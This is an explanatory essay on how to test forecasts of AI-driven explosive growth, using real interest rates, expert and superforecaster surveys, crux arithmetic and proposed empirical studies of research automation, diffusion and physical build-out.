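Financial markets could signal an acceleration before economic statistics do, because prices depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that if people expect explosive growth, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise well before it happens.

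People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in ten years also have little reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer more. A standard approximation, leaving out the risk of death, is

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth,

where *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1 and impatience is 1% a year, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of about 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives about 31%.

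Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2.5% in 2025. Brown reports higher borrowing costs in 2026, but real rates are nowhere near 31%, or even 10%. Investors as a group clearly don't think explosive growth is likely in the next few decades.

They could still think it possible, however. Ten years of 30% growth would make people almost 14 times as rich, and an extra dollar would then be worth very little to them. The price of a bond therefore depends mostly on the futures in which growth stays ordinary, and its interest rate doesn't reflect a simple average of growth rates across all possible futures. Under the same assumptions as before, a small chance of explosive growth or extinction raises the ten-year rate as follows.

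| Chance that it happens | Added by ten years of 30% growth | Added by extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 6.5 points | 7.4 points |

A one-point rise in interest rates is hard to interpret, since government deficits or heavy borrowing to build data centres could also cause one. The bond market is therefore good evidence that investors don't see a 50% chance of transformation within ten years, but little evidence of whether they would put the chance at 2% or 10%.

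Interest rates could also stay low while some investors expect a boom. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs have a strong reason to save more, which pushes rates down. If most of the gains go to a few shareholders, other people won't expect to be richer, so they won't borrow more. Investors who take AI most seriously may prefer buying shares in chip makers to betting against government bonds.

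Finally, investors may be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument is most convincing to people who trust markets to combine scattered information well. But bond traders have no past cases of transformative AI to learn from either, and a technologist who thinks most economists have underestimated AI has little reason to trust bond traders more than economists.

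## What evidence would narrow the disagreement?

Growth figures will eventually show who was right, but perhaps only once an acceleration is well under way. An earlier test would be more useful, provided both sides agreed beforehand on what its result would mean. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such tests in a pilot study published in August 2025. They identified a possible result that would nearly resolve the disagreement over whether AI progress will speed up, but none that would resolve the disagreement over how a speed-up would affect the world.

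### The METR pilot

In a METR survey, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. The experts had done machine learning research or had experience forecasting AI.

The study measured progress in effective compute. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration means effective compute grows as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

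This bar is higher than it sounds, because growth rates compound. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. If better algorithms also tripled efficiency every year, effective compute grew 12- to 18-fold a year. To fit three years of that growth into one, effective compute would have to grow about 1,700- to 5,800-fold a year. If training compute kept growing at its old pace, software would have to become about 400 to 1,000 times as efficient each year. In the earlier example, where automation raised research effort tenfold overnight, efficiency grew only about 80-fold a year.

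The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that evaluations showed AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates.

Participants would have learned little from AI's success on shorter tasks. Many already expected AI to beat people by 2027 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day. One pointed out that developers would end up training for the test, even unintentionally. Another thought the test left out the novelty and open-ended planning that matter most in research.

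AI doesn't seem to have met the month-long condition yet. METR can't reliably measure tasks longer than 16 hours, and a working month is about 160 hours. OpenAI claims only that its "research intern" can handle tasks of a few days, and in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors rejected both results. Newer models might do better, and companies may have unpublished results. The forecast also has little time left, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by January 2027.

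The pilot also asked about four extreme effects on society, including global energy use halving or doubling within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap didn't close. If 18% and 0.5% both doubled, the gap would grow from 17.5 percentage points to 35.

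In their written explanations, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they doubted that even AGI would transform energy use, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. So part of the gap comes from picturing different events, but much of it would remain if everyone pictured AGI. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* notes that people who disagree often see the world differently, which limits what a list of conditional questions can reveal.

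With so few participants, each median depends on the one or two people in the middle of the group. METR calls the results only suggestive. It says that some participants seem to have misunderstood the definitions, and that answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

### What makes a good crux?

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. That is true only if AI succeeds. A consistent forecaster's overall probability has to be

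*q* × (probability if the event happens) + (1 − *q*) × (probability if it doesn't),

where *q* is the probability of the event. Suppose that one expert and one superforecaster hold exactly the median views, and both give AI a 30% chance of passing the month-long test.

| | Expert's chance of acceleration | Superforecaster's chance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 8% | 12 |
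| If AI passes | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 |
| If AI fails | 19.8% | 3.7% | 16.1 |

The two possible gaps, weighted by their 30% and 70% chances, average 12 points, the same as the original gap. This holds for any event to which both people give the same probability. Learning whether the event happens can bring them closer or push them further apart, but they can't both expect it to bring them closer on average.

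A useful crux is an event whose probability the two forecasters dispute, though they agree on how it would change the chance of acceleration. Suppose instead that the expert gives AI a 60% chance of passing a different test and the superforecaster gives it 12%. Both would put the chance of acceleration at 30% if AI passes and 5% if it fails. Their overall forecasts are again 20% and 8%, but this time they would agree once they knew the result, whether AI passed or failed.

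Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a "convergent crux" if its answer should bring two people's views closer together, and a "divergent crux" if it should push them further apart. They measure this effect separately from how much each person would learn from the answer. Two people can both learn a great deal and still disagree as much as before if their views shift by the same amount in the same direction.

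Answering a question that experts disagree on won't necessarily bring their views on AI risk much closer. In one study, participants estimated the chance that the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was 43% among participants worried about AI and 2% among sceptics. They also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in each case. If such growth happened, the worried group's median was 26% and the sceptics' was 0.5%. If it didn't, the medians were about 20% and 0.1%. The groups would remain at least 19 points apart either way.

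Famous mathematical problems are a weak test of growth forecasts for the same reason. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The experts disagreed, with a quarter giving 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues. Yet OpenAI's announcement of a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, didn't persuade Moll and Imas to expect explosive growth.

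On other questions both sides expect nearly the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much capacity large data centres would have by the end of 2030, compared with 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert said 92 gigawatts and the median superforecaster 86, a statistically insignificant difference. A figure near 90 would fit both forecasts. If capacity reached 200 gigawatts, both groups would be surprised, but they might draw quite different conclusions from it.

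The arithmetic holds for each person but not necessarily for group medians, because a different person may be in the middle for each question. On one question about evidence of misaligned AI, the worried group's median chance of catastrophe was 20% if the evidence appeared and 12% if it didn't, although the group's overall median was never below 20%. The pilot's medians of 20% and 20.5% may have a similar explanation. If they were one person's views, learning whether AI can do a month of research would barely change that person's estimate of whether AI progress will speed up.

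### How hard are such questions to find?

Participants and researchers in the adversarial collaboration came up with about 250 ideas, and one of the best would have closed only about 5% of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to have a single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. That is plausible but not necessarily true. For example, the invented pair above could argue for years about whether AI will pass the test.

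Answering several weaker questions might narrow the disagreement more than answering a single stronger one. But the study didn't measure how the questions overlap, so nobody knows whether five answers that each close 5% of the gap would together close 25% of it or little more than 5%.

Asking people what would change their minds seems to produce more informative forecasting questions than choosing popular ones. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about which events would change their views on human extinction from AI, and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers. Eight forecasters rated the questions. Those with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Even so, the forecasters would learn only about 6% as much from the answer to the best question in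 the comparison as from knowing whether extinction would happen.

Eight raters is a small sample, and extinction is a different subject from growth. But researchers could use the method cheaply before paying for a large study of growth. They would ask people on each side how likely each result is and what they would forecast after seeing it. If both sides give the same probabilities, or would interpret the result differently, the money is probably better spent on another study.

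### Three indicators from public data

Shenk's essay in AI Frontiers proposes watching figures that governments already collect: wages by occupation, the adoption of AI in regulated industries, and research output per dollar. In May 2026, Shenk thought these figures favoured the sceptics, though not decisively. Wage gaps between occupations weren't shrinking, AI use was below 10% in most sectors, and scientific productivity showed no upturn. But Shenk points out that people who expect explosive growth aren't making a claim about 2026. These results shouldn't change many minds if both sides expected them.

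The wage indicator tests which work AI can do. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs, Shenk takes this as support for Acemoglu's view that AI will struggle with work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success. If wage gaps shrink faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably learning the harder work too.

However, wages are a poor guide to growth. If AI makes most work cheap and nursing remains a bottleneck, nurses should become scarce and well paid even while the economy grows very quickly. Jones and Tonetti found the same pattern in past automation. Wage gaps could also shrink because lawyers' pay falls towards nurses', which would show that AI can do legal work but not whether it can do nursing. Both sides should therefore expect high wages for work that AI can't yet do.

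Adoption in health care and other regulated industries is more useful evidence. Shenk recommends looking at the trend instead of the level. If adoption spreads from technology and finance into hospitals, regulation and liability are proving easier to overcome than sceptics thought. If it levels off there, regulation and liability are holding AI back.

A technologist could reasonably reply that a plateau would show only what happens with AI that still needs a lot of supervision. It also wouldn't rule out fast growth elsewhere. By Shenk's figures, health care is about 18% of American GDP. If people kept doing all the work in health care while AI did everything else for free, output in the earlier model with an elasticity of 0.5 could still rise 5.6-fold, or nearly 19% a year for a decade, even if none of the displaced workers found other jobs. Under the same assumptions, a plateau across half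 the economy would limit output to twice its current level.

Research output per dollar is the measure most relevant to the dispute over growth, because Moll and Imas also think sustained double-digit growth would require automated research to make technology improve explosively. Shenk suggests tracking patents per research dollar, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. The key sign of automated research would be output that rises with spending on computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

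Patents are the easiest of these to misread. AI can help draft them, so patents could multiply as lines of code have, without a matching rise in useful inventions. Trial success rates are much harder to inflate, but they take years to change. Shenk thinks enough data already exists but gets too little attention. That seems right for wages and patents but wrong for progress inside AI companies, which hold most of the useful records.

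### Three disputes from the RAND review

In their review, Sarma and colleagues list three cruxes and suggest what might resolve each. Language models wrote most of the first draft and people checked it, so the review is more useful as an overview of the debate than as independent evidence.

One disagreement is over whether today's methods can reach AGI with only more computing power and data. To test this, Sarma and colleagues would watch training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect scores on existing tests to keep rising, so the more useful evidence is whether the models can handle new kinds of problems, work out causes, and carry out long tasks with many steps. If these abilities stall despite a huge increase in spending, the case that AGI requires new methods gets stronger.

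The review sets no pass mark and acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of telling real generalisation from clever pattern-matching. A technologist and a sceptic could therefore look at the same model and both claim to be right. An answer would mainly help predict when AGI will arrive, and would do little to persuade an economist who already assumes AGI and still expects 4% growth.

The disagreement also depends on how quickly AI will improve once it matches people at the main kinds of thinking. The review recommends tracking how much AI research AI does. It proposes that planners reconsider slow forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Anthropic's figure of 26% of research "led" by Claude can't be compared directly with the one-half threshold, because leading work under supervision isn't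 the same as automating it.

The review also warns that research may need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI might do 80% of the research in 2028 while progress is no faster than in 2025. A technologist and an economist could then interpret the same figures in opposite ways and, as CAS LMU's *Polarization and Disagreement* explains, disagree even more without either being irrational. It would therefore be better to measure both AI's share of the research and the pace of progress.

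Growth figures might provide an early warning. The review cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow take-off, in which the economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow take-off would mean growth far above most economists' forecasts. But if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before companies put it to use, growth figures may not provide that warning.

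The remaining crux is diffusion, or how quickly AGI would change the economy once it exists. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence can resolve this dispute step by step. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but AI has had little visible effect on national statistics, and each side has an explanation for that. They suggest that resolving the dispute may require seeing how systems far more capable than today's deal with the obstacles to diffusion, or a better theory of how capable AI must be to overcome them.

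National statistics probably won't narrow the disagreement, but other evidence could. AI is already cheap and very capable in a few narrow kinds of work. Researchers can study what becomes scarce there and whether spending and further AI progress remove the new bottleneck. Such studies would test the mechanisms both sides use to forecast an economy with AGI, although they wouldn't reproduce one.

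### Studies that could test the mechanisms

The following studies address five of these mechanisms. The predictions follow from each side's arguments, though many people would predict something in between. The times are rough estimates.

| Study | Unknown it informs | Technologists expect | Economists expect | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary computing power and staff separately in AI research | Whether extra AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power | Much faster progress from extra researchers alone | Little gain without more experiments | 6–18 months | Small experiments may not predict results at the frontier |
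| Year-long trials of whole teams | How much of the time saved reaches finished products | Gains that grow with each new model | Gains that shrink at review, approval and sale | 1–2 years | The tools change during the trial |
| Audited laboratory data | Whether AI progress is speeding up because of AI | Faster progress than staff and chips can explain | A steady pace despite more automation | 2–3 years | Companies control access, and progress is hard to measure |
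| Compare mathematics with fields that need physical trials | Whether cheap thinking speeds up science as a whole | Physical fields follow after a few years | Mathematics stays far ahead | 2–3 years for mathematics, 5–10 for medicine | Mathematics is unusually easy to automate |
| Track how fast robots and factories can be built | How quickly the physical economy could expand | Building times fall sharply as AI takes over design and construction | Permits, parts and skilled labour keep expansion slow | 3–5 years | Today's pace reflects today's demand |

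Ho and Whitfill argued in a 2025 essay that the debate about a software explosion needs experiments. Whitfill and Wu used company data to estimate how well researchers can replace computing power, and got two incompatible elasticities, 2.6 and about zero. An experiment could give several groups the same research problem but different numbers of AI researchers and different amounts of computing power for experiments.

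Suppose researchers and computing power matter equally at the start, and one group gets ten times as many AI researchers but no extra computing power. Its total research effort would rise 4.6-fold if the elasticity is 2.6, but not at all if it is zero. Even a fairly small experiment could distinguish between these two answers, although 27 company-years of data could not.

The weakness is that the two estimates differed over the size of the experiments that matter. Tests on small models might show that AI researchers can do without much computing power, even if that isn't true for frontier models. The groups should repeat the tests at several model sizes. If extra researchers become less useful as models get bigger, technologists would have reason to expect less from automated research. If their usefulness stays the same across a thousandfold range of model sizes, economists would have less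 reason to treat computing power as a bottleneck.

In METR's second trial, individual developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A trial could avoid this by randomly assigning entire teams to work with or without AI for a year, then measuring everything they finish and how much customers buy or use it. Few teams would now agree to give up AI altogether, but a company could give some teams the newest models and others last year's. The comparison would show how much one generation of progress adds to finished work.

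Such a trial is affordable only if the effect is large. Suppose the yearly output of similar teams typically varies by about 40%. A trial would need about 75 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% gain, but only about six in each to detect a doubling. A cheap trial that found no doubling would therefore be informative, but telling a 5% gain from a 20% one would be expensive. Companies that volunteer may also be unusually good at using AI, so the results could overstate the gain for the economy as a whole.

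Sarma and colleagues say laboratories hold the most informative records of AI's role in research, such as productivity figures and logs of code changes. They suggest laboratories could share these records with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium. The outside evaluators that Amodei called for in September could serve as the independent evaluators. They would need figures for staff, computing power and AI's share of the work, along with a measure of progress that the company hadn't chosen.

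One year of such data might not be enough to distinguish returns to research of 1.2 from returns of 0.8, as the earlier comparison showed. After two years, software efficiency would be about 12 times its starting level with returns of 1.2, compared with about 7 times with returns of 0.8. After three years, the figures would be about 54 and 15 times, a difference that measurement errors probably couldn't hide. By then, though, a real acceleration would already have changed AI a great deal.

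Auditors would also have trouble measuring effective compute, which is the amount of computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model. They could rerun old methods at a small scale. But if efficiency rose 1,000-fold in a year, nobody could afford the computing power to match the newest models with last year's methods, so the estimate would be least reliable when progress is fastest, which is the case people care about.

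Mathematicians need little more than time to think and a way to check proofs, so mathematics shows what happens when thinking becomes plentiful. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts suggest that the number of results could rise very quickly. Researchers should count how many of these results other people confirm and then use, since a surge in proofs that nobody reads would resemble the surge in phone apps that attracted no extra downloads.

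Drug development is one test of whether faster thinking is enough to speed up progress. Suppose a drug takes two years of design and analysis and eight years of trials. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the drug would still take eight years, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. A technologist could answer that AI will also choose better drugs. If three in ten candidates succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. The success rate of AI-designed drugs is therefore a better test than the time to approval, and both sides should be able to agree on what a large rise in it would mean for medicine. They might still disagree about how much it would add to GDP.

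A study of robots and factories would be the most relevant to the gap that METR's pilot couldn't close, because the superforecasters cited physical barriers when they doubted that even AGI would cause extreme change. Researchers could record how long new factories, power stations and chip plants take to go from approval to full production, and how fast the output of capable robots grows. They should also record what causes each delay, since AI could relieve a shortage of engineers more easily than it could speed up a permit.

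Experts who agree about what AI can do could still forecast very different decades if they disagree about how quickly the number of robots doubles. Suppose the world has one million robots that can each do a person's work, and it needs 100 million to transform the economy. Reaching that number requires about 6.6 doublings, which would take less than seven years if the number doubles every year, but about twenty if it doubles every three years.

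However, companies build at a pace that suits the profits they expect, so slow building today wouldn't prove that fast building is impossible. America's wartime boom in the early 1940s shows how much the pace can change. The most informative projects would be those where buyers will pay almost anything for speed, as some already do for AI data centres. If those projects still take years because builders must wait for transformers, permits or electricians, technologists should lower their forecasts for the years just after AGI. If building times keep falling as AI does more of the planning, economists will have less reason to assume that physical limits will hold growth near its usual rate.
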